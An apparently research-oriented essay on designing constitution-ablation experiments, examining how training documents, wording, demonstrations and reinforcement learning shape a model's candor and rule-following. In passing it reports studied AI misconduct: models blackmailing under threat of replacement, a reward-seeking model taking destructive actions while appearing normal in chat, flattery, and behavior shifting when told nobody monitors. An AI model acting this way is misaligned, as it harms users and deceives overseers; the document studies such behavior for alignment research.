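Other researchers have proposed similar controls. *Context Awareness* tests whether training 11 models to have particular personas, using a method based on Constitutional AI, protects them from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. If a persona protects a model, the reason could be the persona's values or the training procedure.

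In a discussion of this work, Birardi proposed a "neutral constitution" that would keep the procedure but replace all the values with traits such as reading what the user writes before responding. Other proposed controls include fine-tuning on varied data with no constitution behind it, which would show whether any extra training makes a model harder to change. These controls were only plans, but they separate the possible causes much as the arms above do.

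It's difficult to write a completely neutral control document. A generator given a section on mistakes and spoiled work could easily write about an assistant that admits an error, and a model trained on a few thousand such stories might become more candid. The judge that counts frank assistants and white lies should therefore check the control documents too.

A document can also be so neutral that it removes the topic along with the principles. To measure topic salience, the experimenter needs documents that discuss white lies without recommending anything. The source could be a history of opinions about them that gives equal space to people who approved and people who didn't. The beekeeping column could mention that readers disagree about whether an assistant should praise an ugly label, and end before the assistant replies.

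In the invented example, the edited constitution led to 74% candor and the handbook to 66%. If models trained on the history of white lies scored 73%, the topic alone could explain most of that gap, whereas a score of 66% would make the other principles in the constitution the more likely cause.

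## Separating the principle from its wording and style

Two sets of documents can match in topic and token count but still differ in style. A generator may use a cooler tone and more bullet points when it writes about a frank assistant than when it writes about a kind flatterer. A model can learn these habits along with the principle. If the models trained on the two sets then differ in candor, the experimenter has to work out whether the principle or the style caused the difference.

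### How documents with equal token counts differ

These are some ways in which the documents for version A (no white lies) and version B (kind white lies) could differ by accident:

| Difference | How it could arise | The false effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Frank replies come with suggestions, so version A's documents average 800 tokens and version B's 500 | In 40 million tokens, version B gets 80,000 documents and version A only 50,000, so the B models see their rule in more situations |
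| Tone | Version A's assistant is brisk and version B's is warm | A model that has only become brisk looks candid |
| Format | Version A's criticism comes in numbered lists | The model criticizes whenever a user asks for a list |
| Emphasis | Version A's documents call the rule essential, while version B's mention theirs in passing | Version A's principle seems more influential than it is |
| Repetition | Version A's documents repeat one sentence, while version B's rephrase it | The A models recite their rule better |
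| Concreteness | Version A's documents show conversations, while version B's describe a policy | The A models act on their rule more often because they have seen it applied |

Models easily pick up accidental patterns of this kind. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The reply contained the correct sum, so something about the form of the question must have led the model to contradict the user. The researchers traced many similar failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to unintended patterns in its fine-tuning data.

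A model with this habit would do very well on a candor test of questions like "Is my poem good?" unless the test included some good poems. Rewording the questions may not expose the habit, because when Murray and colleagues reworded prompts that had caused failures, the failure rates dropped only slightly.

Baines and colleagues found evidence that concrete examples make training documents more effective. Some of their documents about a fictional shipping Charter showed an AI applying the Charter's rules to particular cases. Training on the full set raised compliance with two rules that the later demonstrations left out, from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. When they replaced the worked examples of those two rules with the same number of tokens of general description, the improvement shrank in both models. An experimenter whose generator happens to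 write more worked examples for version A could easily mistake the effect of those examples for the effect of a more powerful principle.

Paired plans can also give both versions the same length, format and number of worked examples, but they can't match everything. For instance, Li and colleagues made two of their specs about the same length, but those specs could still have differed in tone or concreteness.

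### Comparing the effect of meaning with the effect of wording

The experimenter can measure how much the wording matters by writing each version in several ways. Suppose she writes the section of the constitution on honesty in four styles, then deletes the rule against white lies from each. She now has eight texts, and she generates documents and trains models for each one. The following candor scores are invented for illustration:

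| Style | Original | Rule deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88 | 78 | 10 |
| Warm | 82 | 69 | 13 |
| Formal | 91 | 75 | 16 |
| Conversational | 83 | 74 | 9 |
| Mean | 86 | 74 | 12 |

Changing only the style moves the score for the original by up to nine points. If she had used only one text per version, she might have measured an effect of 22 points by comparing the formal original with the warm deletion, or four points by comparing the warm original with the plain deletion.

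Comparing texts in the same style avoids this. If *d* is the difference in one style, *K* the number of styles and *s* the standard deviation of the differences, then a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the deletion is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt K} = 12 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{3.16}{\sqrt 4} \approx 12 \pm 5$$

where *t* is 3.18 for four styles. The effect is probably between 7 and 17 points, so the rule matters however she words it.

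If the four differences had been 30, −8, 25 and 1, the mean would still be 12, but the interval would run from about −17 to 41. She couldn't say that deleting the rule lowers candor in general, only that it seems to in some wordings. More test questions wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes from having only four wordings. Some of the spread could also be chance variation between training runs, and she would need several runs per text to distinguish that from the effect of wording.

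Mixing all four styles into one set of documents for each version takes less compute. It prevents one odd phrase from determining the result, but it gives no estimate of how much the wording matters.

### Rules that say what the assistant doesn't do

The wordings should also vary in whether they state the rule as a negative. Baines and colleagues mention that models can learn negated statements poorly, so training on "the model does not value X" may teach the model to value X. For example, a model trained on thousands of documents saying that AI assistants don't tell white lies might mostly learn to associate AI assistants with white lies.

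The word "not" in the original principle could distort its comparison with the reversal, "The assistant tells white lies to spare people's feelings," which has no negation. If training on the original did little to make models candid while training on the reversal made them flatter people, the experimenter might conclude that kindness is easier to teach than honesty, when the word "not" had caused the difference. A positive version of the original would be "The assistant gives its real opinion, even when a small lie would be kinder."

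The same problem can arise when deleting a rule. If the generator has information about the deleted rule, it might write that the assistant has no policy against white lies, which brings the subject back and could be read as permission. It's better for the documents not to mention the rule.

### Paraphrases that carry the writer's preferences

Checking that paraphrases mean the same thing may not be enough, because a model can pass on a preference through its choice of words. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait.

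In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated topics, such as how microscopes work. They used a judge model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning, and removed any that contained words related to dolphins. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. This copy named the dolphin as its favorite animal about 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no instruction about animals.

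The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the original sentences insulted dolphins. But it varied a lot between animals: with unrelated sentences, it was 11 points for eagles, two or three for wolves and elephants, and not clearly different from zero for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for tigers with Llama 3.1 8B and finds that a single steering vector accounts for it.

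In a constitution ablation, the prompt for version A's generator favors candor, much as the paraphraser's prompt favored dolphins. Small word choices in the generator's documents might make a model trained on them more candid, even if the documents are about something like tax software. Version A would have caused that change by being in the generator's prompt, but the model wouldn't have learned candor by reading about the principle.

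One possible check is to have a copy of the generator rewrite both sets of documents with neither version of the constitution in its prompt. If the gap in candor shrinks a lot while the content stays the same, the original phrasing was probably contributing to it. Another check is to use a generator from a different family than the model being trained. Gisler and colleagues used the same model in both roles and describe the evidence for transmission between different models as mixed. They tested only preferences about animals, so subliminal learning may matter much less for something like honesty.

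### Finding repeated patterns before training

Other patterns are visible only across many documents. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to show "appropriate agency", so the team generated conversations in which the assistant asked users to clarify vague requests. Each conversation was reasonable, but there were so many that the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

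The team then built a three-step procedure for finding such patterns:

1. Scan: a language model reads batches of training examples and lists the structures, rhetorical habits and behaviors that recur in each batch.
2. Cluster: the lists are merged, keeping only patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
3. Count: a judge model counts each remaining pattern in a larger sample, once with a loose definition and once with a strict one.

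Google DeepMind used this procedure to investigate a model that did worse than expected on a test in which it played a therapist and another model played a client with delusions. Too many of the training examples opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that this led the model to confirm delusions too. To test this, they removed all of these examples and trained again. In a separate run, they removed examples whose first sentence directly agreed or disagreed with the user's premise.

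| Pattern removed | Rate in the model's responses before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer openings | 52% | 41% |
| Emotionally validating openings | 26% | 20% |

The filtering changed how the models wrote, but their scores for confirming delusions stayed about the same, so the suspected habit probably wasn't the cause. Both patterns remained common after filtering, which suggests the models had learned them partly from other data.

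An experimenter running a constitution ablation could use the procedure to count every pattern in both arms' documents and compare the results. One pattern to look for is what Google DeepMind calls a conversion arc, in which a character is annoyed with the AI and then realizes it was right. This would come naturally in version A's documents, where the beekeeper might sulk about his label before thanking the assistant, but there's no reason for it in version B's, where the assistant praises the label. The A models might then learn that people always come round to the AI's opinion, and stick to their criticism for that reason. If 30% of version A's documents have this arc and 2% of version B's do, the experimenter can rewrite the version A documents that have it, or remove them along with their partners in version B, and see whether the gap in candor remains.

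The trained model can also pick up the generator's small verbal habits. Besides the invented Dr. Rodriguez, Brzozowski and colleagues recovered the figure 47% from models trained on three unrelated subjects (drug approval, code comments and Roman concrete). The words "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking" turned up for all five subjects. These habits do little harm if both arms share them, but a generator might use "groundbreaking" more often for a frank assistant than for a polite one.

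Reading the documents is a poor substitute for counting. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine learning researchers correctly predicted a dataset's side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%.

Differences in how the documents were made can also mislead an experimenter who looks for a principle inside the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* describes 54 small models trained to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. But the training method and the way the data was generated still strongly affected how easily they could detect a quirk from a model's internal workings. A principle may therefore be easier to detect in the A models than in the B models without being held more strongly.

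### Damage that looks like a change in values

Training on a narrow set of documents can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, and the damage can resemble a change in values. Google DeepMind's synthetic data contained no tool calls, and some models trained on it became worse at using tools. A model that can't use a tool may give a made-up reason for not using it, which looks like a refusal on principle. A damaged model might also give a vague answer about a business plan because it can no longer follow the question, and a judge could mark the answer as evasive.

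Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* looks for damage in model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular trait they want to study. Most of those tested had become much less consistent in their preferences and worse at following instructions. They usually kept their scores on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, so a general knowledge test can miss this kind of damage.

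Some of the models also brought up details from their training documents when they were irrelevant to the prompt. The documents for one group described a fictional AI called PRISM-4, made by a fictional institute called Nexus. Of 18,584 responses, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these, the mention was unrelated to the prompt in 41%. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of a book, one model named PRISM-4.

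Readers disputed how much of this was damage. One model had opened and closed its written reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%, but a commenter who had worked on these models explained that they were deliberately trained in a format without reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well. Neither objection, though reasonable, explains why a model would mention PRISM-4 when asked about a book.

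What looks like damage to a model's abilities can also be a change of style. *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities* argues that when a model gets worse after training on another model's responses, this is mainly because it has started to reason in an unfamiliar style. As evidence, the researchers report that further training on the model's own kind of responses restores its abilities.

If training damages both arms of an ablation equally, much of the damage should cancel out when the experimenter compares them. But if version B's documents are more repetitive, the B models may be damaged more. The experimenter should test every arm on following instructions, using tools and answering simple questions, and search the responses for names and phrases from the documents. Google DeepMind found that mixing its synthetic conversations with ordinary fine-tuning data helped a lot to prevent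 such losses. An ablation can also mix in ordinary data, as long as every arm gets the same data.

A few candor questions can also check comprehension. For example, the user could ask for an opinion of a business plan and for the amount of money it requests. If the B models praise the plan and get the amount right, they have processed at least part of it, so the praise is more likely to be flattery than confusion.

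## What later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to the difference

After training on its documents, a model still has to learn to chat, and it usually goes through reinforcement learning. People use only the final model, and by then the difference between the arms may have disappeared or grown much larger.

Let *L* stand for all the training that follows the documents, including the demonstrations, their order, and the tasks and graders in reinforcement learning. The effect of the edit then depends on *L*:

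$$\Delta(L) = \bar Y(A, L) - \bar Y(B, L)$$

Here *Ȳ*(*A*, *L*) is the average score of models trained on version A's documents and then put through *L*. Both terms need the same *L*, and only the documents should differ.

Even when both arms receive the same later training, the result may be uninformative, because Δ can be large for one *L* and close to zero for another. If the shared chat data contained thousands of replies that gently criticize users' poems, both arms would become candid, and the rule against white lies would seem to make no difference.

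### A shipping clerk with two possible motives

The most detailed measurements come from Dispatch, the invented shipping world built by Baines and colleagues. The model plays a clerk who receives lists of trading runs and crews and assigns a crew to each run. It can follow either of two rules. The first, the Charter, excludes crews that lack the skill or specialty for a run or have already completed three runs that week. It then gives the run to the remaining crew with the fewest runs that year, with three tie-breakers, regardless of price. The second rule, which the researchers call Coin, gives the run to the cheapest crew.

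One arm trained on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a control arm on ordinary text only. All three then had the same general chat training, followed by 8,192 demonstrations of the task, each ending in a short line that named the chosen crew. The correct crew under the Charter was always also the cheapest, so the demonstrations fit both rules.

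The researchers then tested the models on cases where the rules disagree. They also repeated the last stage with 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, replaced by ones that fit only one rule. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew after training on 190 million tokens of documents:

| Demonstrations | Charter documents | Control | Coin documents | Gap between Charter and Coin arms |
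|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 16% | 19% | 14 points |
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% | 85 points |
| 2% favor the Charter | 92% | 77% | 38% | 54 points |
| 2% favor Coin | 13% | 5% | 0% | 13 points |
| All favor the Charter | 98% | 98% | 92% | 6 points |

The ambiguous demonstrations widened the gap from 14 points to 85, although they contained no information about which rule to follow. This was partly because they taught the models to answer in the right format. Before the demonstrations, 26% of the Charter arm's answers and 29% of the Coin arm's were unusable. But excluding those answers raises the initial gap only to about 19 points, so the demonstrations must also have brought out something the models had learned from the documents but weren't yet acting on consistently. This interaction between documents and demonstrations is much larger than the one the same researchers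 found when they repeated the cheese experiment, perhaps because pretraining hadn't taught the models how to dispatch a ship.

### What 164 demonstrations can undo

Replacing 2% of the demonstrations with ones that favor Coin cut how often the Charter arm chose the Charter's crew from 90% to 13%, although the model still answered questions about the Charter much as before. In the other direction, 164 demonstrations that favor the Charter cut how often the Coin arm chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The Coin arm still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's, by 46% to 38%, so the full results don't support Baines and colleagues' claim that the replacements reversed the preference in both directions.

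With identical demonstrations, the Charter documents always led to more Charter choices than the Coin documents did. In the two headline results, the Charter arm followed the Charter 13% of the time after the replacements and the Coin arm 38%. This gap doesn't show that the Charter documents make a model less likely to follow the Charter, because the two arms also had different demonstrations.

The 164 short answers could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents because they were the only evidence in that stage about which rule to follow. The other 8,028 demonstrations were ambiguous and fit both rules equally well. The 164 answers also had the same format as the test. The control arm, which had no documents about either rule, went from 37% to 77% Charter choices after 164 demonstrations that favored the Charter.

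Training on more documents gave little protection. With a billion tokens about the Charter instead of 190 million, GLM-4.5-Air still chose the Charter's crew only 17% of the time after the demonstrations favoring Coin. Gemma 27B, a smaller model from Google, showed a similar pattern. Its gap was 63 points with ambiguous demonstrations, 13 when 2% of them favored the Charter and 2 when 2% favored Coin. Gemma 4B, the smallest model, chose about the same crews whichever documents it had trained on, so a pilot on a very small model could wrongly suggest that a text has no effect.

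The replacements also changed how the models responded to price. After ambiguous demonstrations, the Charter arm followed the Charter at about the same rate regardless of how much the Charter's crew cost. After demonstrations favoring Coin, it chose that crew less often as the price rose. Testing only one price could therefore lead an experimenter to over- or underestimate how much of the effect remained.

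Conflicting demonstrations can remove most of the documents' effect even when they are balanced. This happened in another mixture, where 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favored the Charter and 10% favored Coin. So equal numbers of frank and flattering replies in the shared chat data may still hide the effect of the rule. To find out what the text can do, an experimenter should remove both kinds of reply before training. But a developer who wants to know how an edit would affect a real product should keep the product's usual data, even if they hide most of the effect.

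Most of these results come from a single training run per condition. The large changes appeared in several models, so they are probably not due to chance, but small gaps, such as the 2 points in Gemma 27B, could easily be noise.

### Rules that the demonstrations leave out

In the last row of the table, the effect disappears for a different reason: every demonstration followed the Charter. The control arm did as well as the Charter arm, at 98%, because the demonstrations alone taught the rules.

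Baines and colleagues avoided this by leaving two of the Charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations: the limit of three runs a week, and a tie-breaker that favors crews with more deferrals that quarter. As mentioned earlier, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53%. That is a clear improvement, but the model still broke them almost half the time.

The improvement shrank when the documents described these clauses without worked examples, but it's unclear by how much. The researchers report a reduction "by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma 27B, which could mean that the improvement fell by that fraction or to that fraction of its former size. GLM-4.5-Air's improvement of 34 points would shrink to about 9 points under the first reading and about 25 under the second.

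In a related experiment on Gemma 12B with ambiguous demonstrations, the usual documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents with no worked examples of any clause raised them only to 37%. So the later training did not eliminate the effect of plain description, but about two thirds of the total effect depended on worked examples.

Training on situations close to the test can also hide a difference that still shows in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on artificial scenarios similar to the blackmail test. But in situations unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. If both arms of an ablation were trained this way, they might blackmail at the same rate and still differ on a subtler test of the same principle.

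### When silence wears a rule away

Ambiguous demonstrations in Dispatch strengthened the effect of the documents. Baines and colleagues found that demonstrations in their other invented setting, the programming language Python 4, could weaken rules the demonstrations never mentioned.

The documents described eight rules for writing code. Four appeared in the later demonstrations, including the two semicolons at the end of each line. The other four didn't, such as writing "AND" in capitals and putting an underscore in large numbers, as in 1_000. The researchers gave each model problems that called for one rule at a time and counted how often it used the rule. These are the average rates for the four rules missing from the demonstrations, in the models whose amount of documents increased with their size:

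| Model | Before demonstrations | After 256 | After 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Models that had not trained on the documents used these rules at most about 1% of the time, so the documents still had an effect at the end. But with 1,024 demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air lost a third of what it had learned and Gemma 12B lost four fifths. Meanwhile, use of the four demonstrated rules went up.

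The researchers found this surprising. It may have happened because they kept only demonstration problems whose solutions didn't use the four missing rules, so the models practiced writing Python 4 without them. Training on any narrow set of examples can also make a model forget things. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a comparison with models fine-tuned on the same amount of unrelated text could.

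If an experimenter filters the chat data by removing every conversation in which candor could matter, the model trains on thousands of conversations in which the assistant never criticizes anyone's work. Both arms may then drift towards the same bland agreeableness. Filtering is still better than leaving in hundreds of flattering replies, but the experimenter should measure candor before and after the chat training to see whether the gap between the arms has narrowed.

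### Differences that only later training reveals

Two models can also behave identically until later training makes them differ. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes an experiment with a 120-billion-parameter open model. The training documents describe AIs that behave badly only in a "quarantine" mode and normally everywhere else. The researchers marked this mode with a newly invented token.

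After the model's general chat training, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice on money, medicine and extreme sports. The instructions in these conversations put the model in quarantine mode. They then tested the model without the special token. A comparison model had the same chat training, dangerous advice and instructions, but no documents or special token.

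After nearly identical later training, the model that had trained on the documents gave risky advice 21% of the time, while the comparison model did so 49% of the time. On six broader tests of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. The effect of the later training therefore depended on whether the model had trained on the documents.

An early test could easily miss a difference that shows up only after further fine-tuning. The researchers tried four instructions on the model with documents. One was plain, and the other three used ordinary words instead of the token to say that the model was in "sandbox", "simulation" or "quarantine" mode. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the model gave no risky advice under any of them. Afterwards, it gave risky advice 21% of the time with the plain instruction, 38% with "sandbox", 43% with "simulation" and 51% with "quarantine".

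If the A and B models seem equally candid after ordinary chat training, an experimenter could fine-tune copies of both on the same few hundred flattering replies and see which starts telling white lies sooner. A difference would be evidence that the text had a lasting effect, though a model that is slower to learn flattery might just be slower to learn in general. Teaching both models an unrelated habit at the same time, such as answering in rhyme, would help check for this.

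The researchers also tested whether the content of the documents mattered. Three alternative sets described a quarantine mode in which the AI related everything to baking, related everything to the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaved as usual. These harmless documents reduced risky advice by about 9 points on average and misconduct on the broader tests by about 13. The documents about unsafe behavior reduced risky advice by about 32 points and misconduct by about 20. Much of the improvement on the broader tests may therefore have come from the idea of a special mode rather than from what the documents said about safety.

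When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, the harmless documents mostly failed, and bad behavior often spread outside quarantine mode. A set combining three kinds of unsafe behavior worked in every run. So a text's content can seem decisive under one kind of later training even if it seems fairly unimportant under another.

The method is less reliable than it looks from these figures. The researchers had tuned it for the 120-billion-parameter model. It didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. Telling the model to give harmful advice during the fine-tuning, then dropping that instruction afterwards, worked as well or better overall.

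### Reinforcement learning and when to stop

Both arms can train on the same text in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning each model trains on its own responses. Even if the experimenter gives every arm the same tasks, grader and number of steps, the arms can be rewarded for different behavior, because a model that never flatters anyone can't be rewarded for flattery.

A simplified calculation shows how this can widen a gap and then close it. Suppose a grader prefers flattery, and every step of training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by the same amount. If *p*ₜ is the share of flattering answers after *t* steps, then

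$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + kt$$

where *k* depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the grader prefers flattery. Suppose models trained on the original rule start out flattering users 2% of the time, and models trained on the reversed rule 30%:

| Training so far (*kt*) | Original rule | Reversed rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| 2 | 13% | 76% | 63 points |
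| 4 | 53% | 96% | 43 points |
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

Reinforcement learning had more than doubled the effect of the edit by the second row and erased it by the last. An experimenter's conclusion would therefore depend on when they stopped training, so it's better to plot the scores throughout training than to report only the final one.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, researchers rewarded models for dangerous advice and found that the point at which the behavior rose sharply varied widely between seeds. If that rise happens to come early in one arm and late in the other, a comparison at a fixed step can show a large gap that has nothing to do with the documents. The obvious remedy is to repeat the reinforcement learning with several seeds for each arm.

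Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in Dispatch. They needed a model that could already reason in writing, so they trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the public chat version. They then rewarded the model for correct assignments on the ambiguous cases.

When the models answered without written reasoning, the Charter documents increased Charter choices by only 8 points over the control, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. The difference was larger after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous cases. The paper's text reports it as 34 points, but its full results list 40% and 20%, a difference of 20. With written reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model often narrowed the choice of crews using ideas from the Charter, sometimes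 quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest one anyway.

The Charter arm had trained on 190 million tokens and the control on 50 million, so this comparison is less well matched than the main one. The extra training may have favored the Charter arm, which makes the small difference more striking. It's unclear why reinforcement learning reduced the effect. Both rules earn the same reward on ambiguous cases, so the grader did not favor Coin. Perhaps comparing prices was easier to get right than applying a series of tie-breakers, and the training strengthened whichever method worked more often.

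Reinforcement learning had mixed results in Python 4 as well. The researchers briefly trained a reasoning version of Gemma 31B on demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to solve programming problems with a tool for running its code. Its use of the rules missing from the demonstrations rose this time but leveled off at around 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

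Kutasov and colleagues found a more durable effect. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only generic fine-tuning on chats and tasks. The second trained on documents about the constitution before the same fine-tuning. The other two also trained on the documents but then had higher-quality fine-tuning, one on avoiding harm and the other on answering questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior.

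The researchers report that the models trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout this training, and that the two kinds of training worked well together, producing a better final model. Only the comparison between the two versions with generic fine-tuning isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two versions also differ from the baseline in their fine-tuning.

This result is compatible with the one from Dispatch because the tasks rewarded behavior that the constitution also recommends. The researchers don't claim that the documents would protect a model whose tasks reward it for cheating. In OpenAI's experiment, which rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, documents about good AI made no significant difference to how models behaved as agents.

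Details that seem irrelevant can change the speed of this training. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of their harmlessness tasks. The user's request stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but scores on the honeypots improved noticeably faster. If only one arm of an ablation had those tool descriptions, the experimenter could easily mistake their effect for the constitution's.

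### Why two studies of blackmail found different effects

Two studies tested whether training on documents about Anthropic's constitution makes a model less likely to blackmail someone, and they differ in the size of the effect and how well the benefits lasted.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a large set of constitutional documents, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They tested about 12,000 stories, none specifically about blackmail, in which an AI stays calm in a difficult conversation, sets a boundary or handles self-criticism well. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the other documents alone.

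In the *Constitutional Midtraining* experiment, Cho and colleagues tested their four models with constitutional documents, and the control without them, at three stages. On average, the models with documents blackmailed less than the control by:

- 18.5 percentage points right after the documents;
- 18.7 points after fine-tuning on chat data;
- 17.5 points after further fine-tuning on school math problems.

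Fine-tuning on chat data made all the models blackmail more, including the control. But the rates rose by about the same amount, so the gap barely changed. Someone who looked only at a model trained on the constitution would have seen it blackmail more after fine-tuning, and might have thought the documents' effect was disappearing.

Right after training on the documents, the models also did better than the control when the user pushed back in a second message, when two values conflicted, and when the instructions said that nobody was monitoring the conversation. These advantages disappeared after the chat fine-tuning, but the models still did better on direct questions about AI safety and about the values in the constitution.

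Cho and colleagues suggest that the documents had a lasting effect on the model's default behavior but not on its ability to resist pressure. This fits most of their results, but the blackmail test is hard to classify as default behavior because the threat of being replaced is surely a form of pressure. The researchers say they don't know why the blackmail results differed.

The main differences between the two studies are:

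| | Cho and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | An open base model | Base versions of Claude models |
| Documents | About the constitution's values | About the constitution, plus many stories |
| Comparison model | Trained on ordinary text instead | Skipped the document stage |
| Later training | Chat data, then math | Chat data, with reinforcement learning on harmlessness in a separate experiment |
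| Effect on blackmail | 17.5 to 18.7 points | 46 points |

Any of these could help explain why one effect is more than twice as large as the other. The stories probably contributed, since Kutasov and colleagues measured their benefit directly. The choice of comparison model may matter too, since only Cho and colleagues controlled for the extra training. The starting rate also limits how much a model can improve, and one that blackmails someone 65% of the time has a lot of room. But nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two studies, so we can only guess how much each contributed.

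The two studies' results on persistence are more consistent than they seem. In both, the effect on blackmail survived the later training that the researchers tried. The advantages that faded in Cho and colleagues' study were on tests of pressure and conflict that the other study didn't report in the same form. Cho and colleagues found the fading and the lasting effects in the same models, so the explanation must involve the tests rather than differences between the studies. The tests may differ in the kind of pressure they apply, for example, or in how closely they resemble the documents or the chat data. Cho and colleagues used no reinforcement learning and much less chat data than a commercial model gets, so the blackmail result might not last through a full training process.

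The evidence from Dispatch is stronger on causes, because Baines and colleagues changed the demonstrations and kept the documents fixed. At least in that setting, a few conflicting demonstrations can remove most of a text's effect, and demonstrations of a rule can make documents about it redundant. The fading in *Constitutional Midtraining* might have a similar cause. For instance, the chat data might have included replies in which the assistant gives in to a persistent user. That would be easy to check by searching for such replies, removing them and repeating the fine-tuning.

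The same approach would work for the rule against white lies. The experimenter saves the A and B models after training them on the documents, then trains copies of the pair further in several ways. One pair gets chat data with no opinions on anyone's work, another gets the same data with 2% flattering replies, a third gets it with 2% frank replies, and a fourth gets reinforcement learning on math. If the gap in candor is 20 points in the first pair and 3 in the second, the flattering replies caused the drop, because both pairs were trained on the same documents.

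## Measuring conduct separately from recall and stated belief

The size of the gap between the A and B models depends on what the experimenter measures. Asking a model what it thinks of white lies is quick and the answers are easy to grade, but testing whether it tells them takes more work and can give very different results.

### Four tests of one rule

Suppose version A forbids white lies and version B recommends them to spare people's feelings. In both sets of training documents, the assistant mostly judges things that people have made, such as the beekeeper's label. The experimenter can then give every model these four tests:

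| Measure | Test | Response that fits version A | Response that fits version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the text | What does the assistant's constitution say about white lies? | It forbids them | It recommends them when they spare feelings |
| Stated endorsement | Is it right for you to tell someone a small lie to be kind? | No | Yes |
| Conduct in a familiar case | A user asks whether the label he has painted for his jam is easy to read. It isn't. | Says that it is hard to read | Says that it is beautifully clear |
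| Conduct in a held-out case | The assistant keeps score at a village quiz. A woman whose team came last asks how they did. | Tells her they came last | Tells her they finished in the middle |

In the quiz, unlike in the documents, nobody has made anything, the answer is a fact instead of an opinion, and the assistant has a job to do and a score sheet to read. The experimenter should write such cases before generating any documents, then search the documents and the demonstrations for anything similar.

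The two versions also have to require different actions. If the woman asked how to do better next year, both would lead to much the same advice. A reply that says only that the evening was lovely needs its own category, because it avoids the question without telling a white lie.

Each test needs a fresh conversation. If the model has just explained the rule, that explanation is part of the prompt for the next question, so the second answer may only show that the model can follow instructions.

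It's best to report the difference between the arms separately for each measure. In an invented example, the arms differ by 85 points on recall, 60 on endorsement, 35 on the jam label and 4 on the quiz. The documents taught the models the rule and changed how they judge people's handiwork, but there is little sign that the principle guides them elsewhere. Reporting only the average difference, 46 points, would hide this.

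### Two models that describe the Charter alike

The clearest example of such a split comes from Dispatch, the invented shipping world. Baines and colleagues compared two GLM-4.5-Air models that had trained on the same 190 million tokens about the Charter. One model then trained only on ambiguous demonstrations, while the other trained on a set in which 2% of the demonstrations favored the cheapest crew.

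The researchers questioned both models in four ways:

- a multiple-choice quiz, with 14 questions on each of the Charter's seven clauses;
- open questions about how the model would pick a crew, to count how many of the Charter's criteria it volunteered;
- similar problems outside the shipping world, such as breaking a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the fictional rules turned up there;
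- conflicts between a rule and profit, such as whether to give an order to the supplier that a fairness policy favors or to a cheaper one.

The two models did about equally well on all four. But when assigning crews, the first model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second 13%. Conversation alone would not have revealed this difference. The researchers compare the result with *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which a model took destructive actions to earn reward but seemed normal in chat tests.

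The second model may still follow the Charter in some situations. The demonstrations that changed its conduct were all crew assignments with very short answers, so they may have affected only its conduct in that format. Testing it in another format would help settle this, for example by having it assign staff to a hospital's night shifts under a similar charter.

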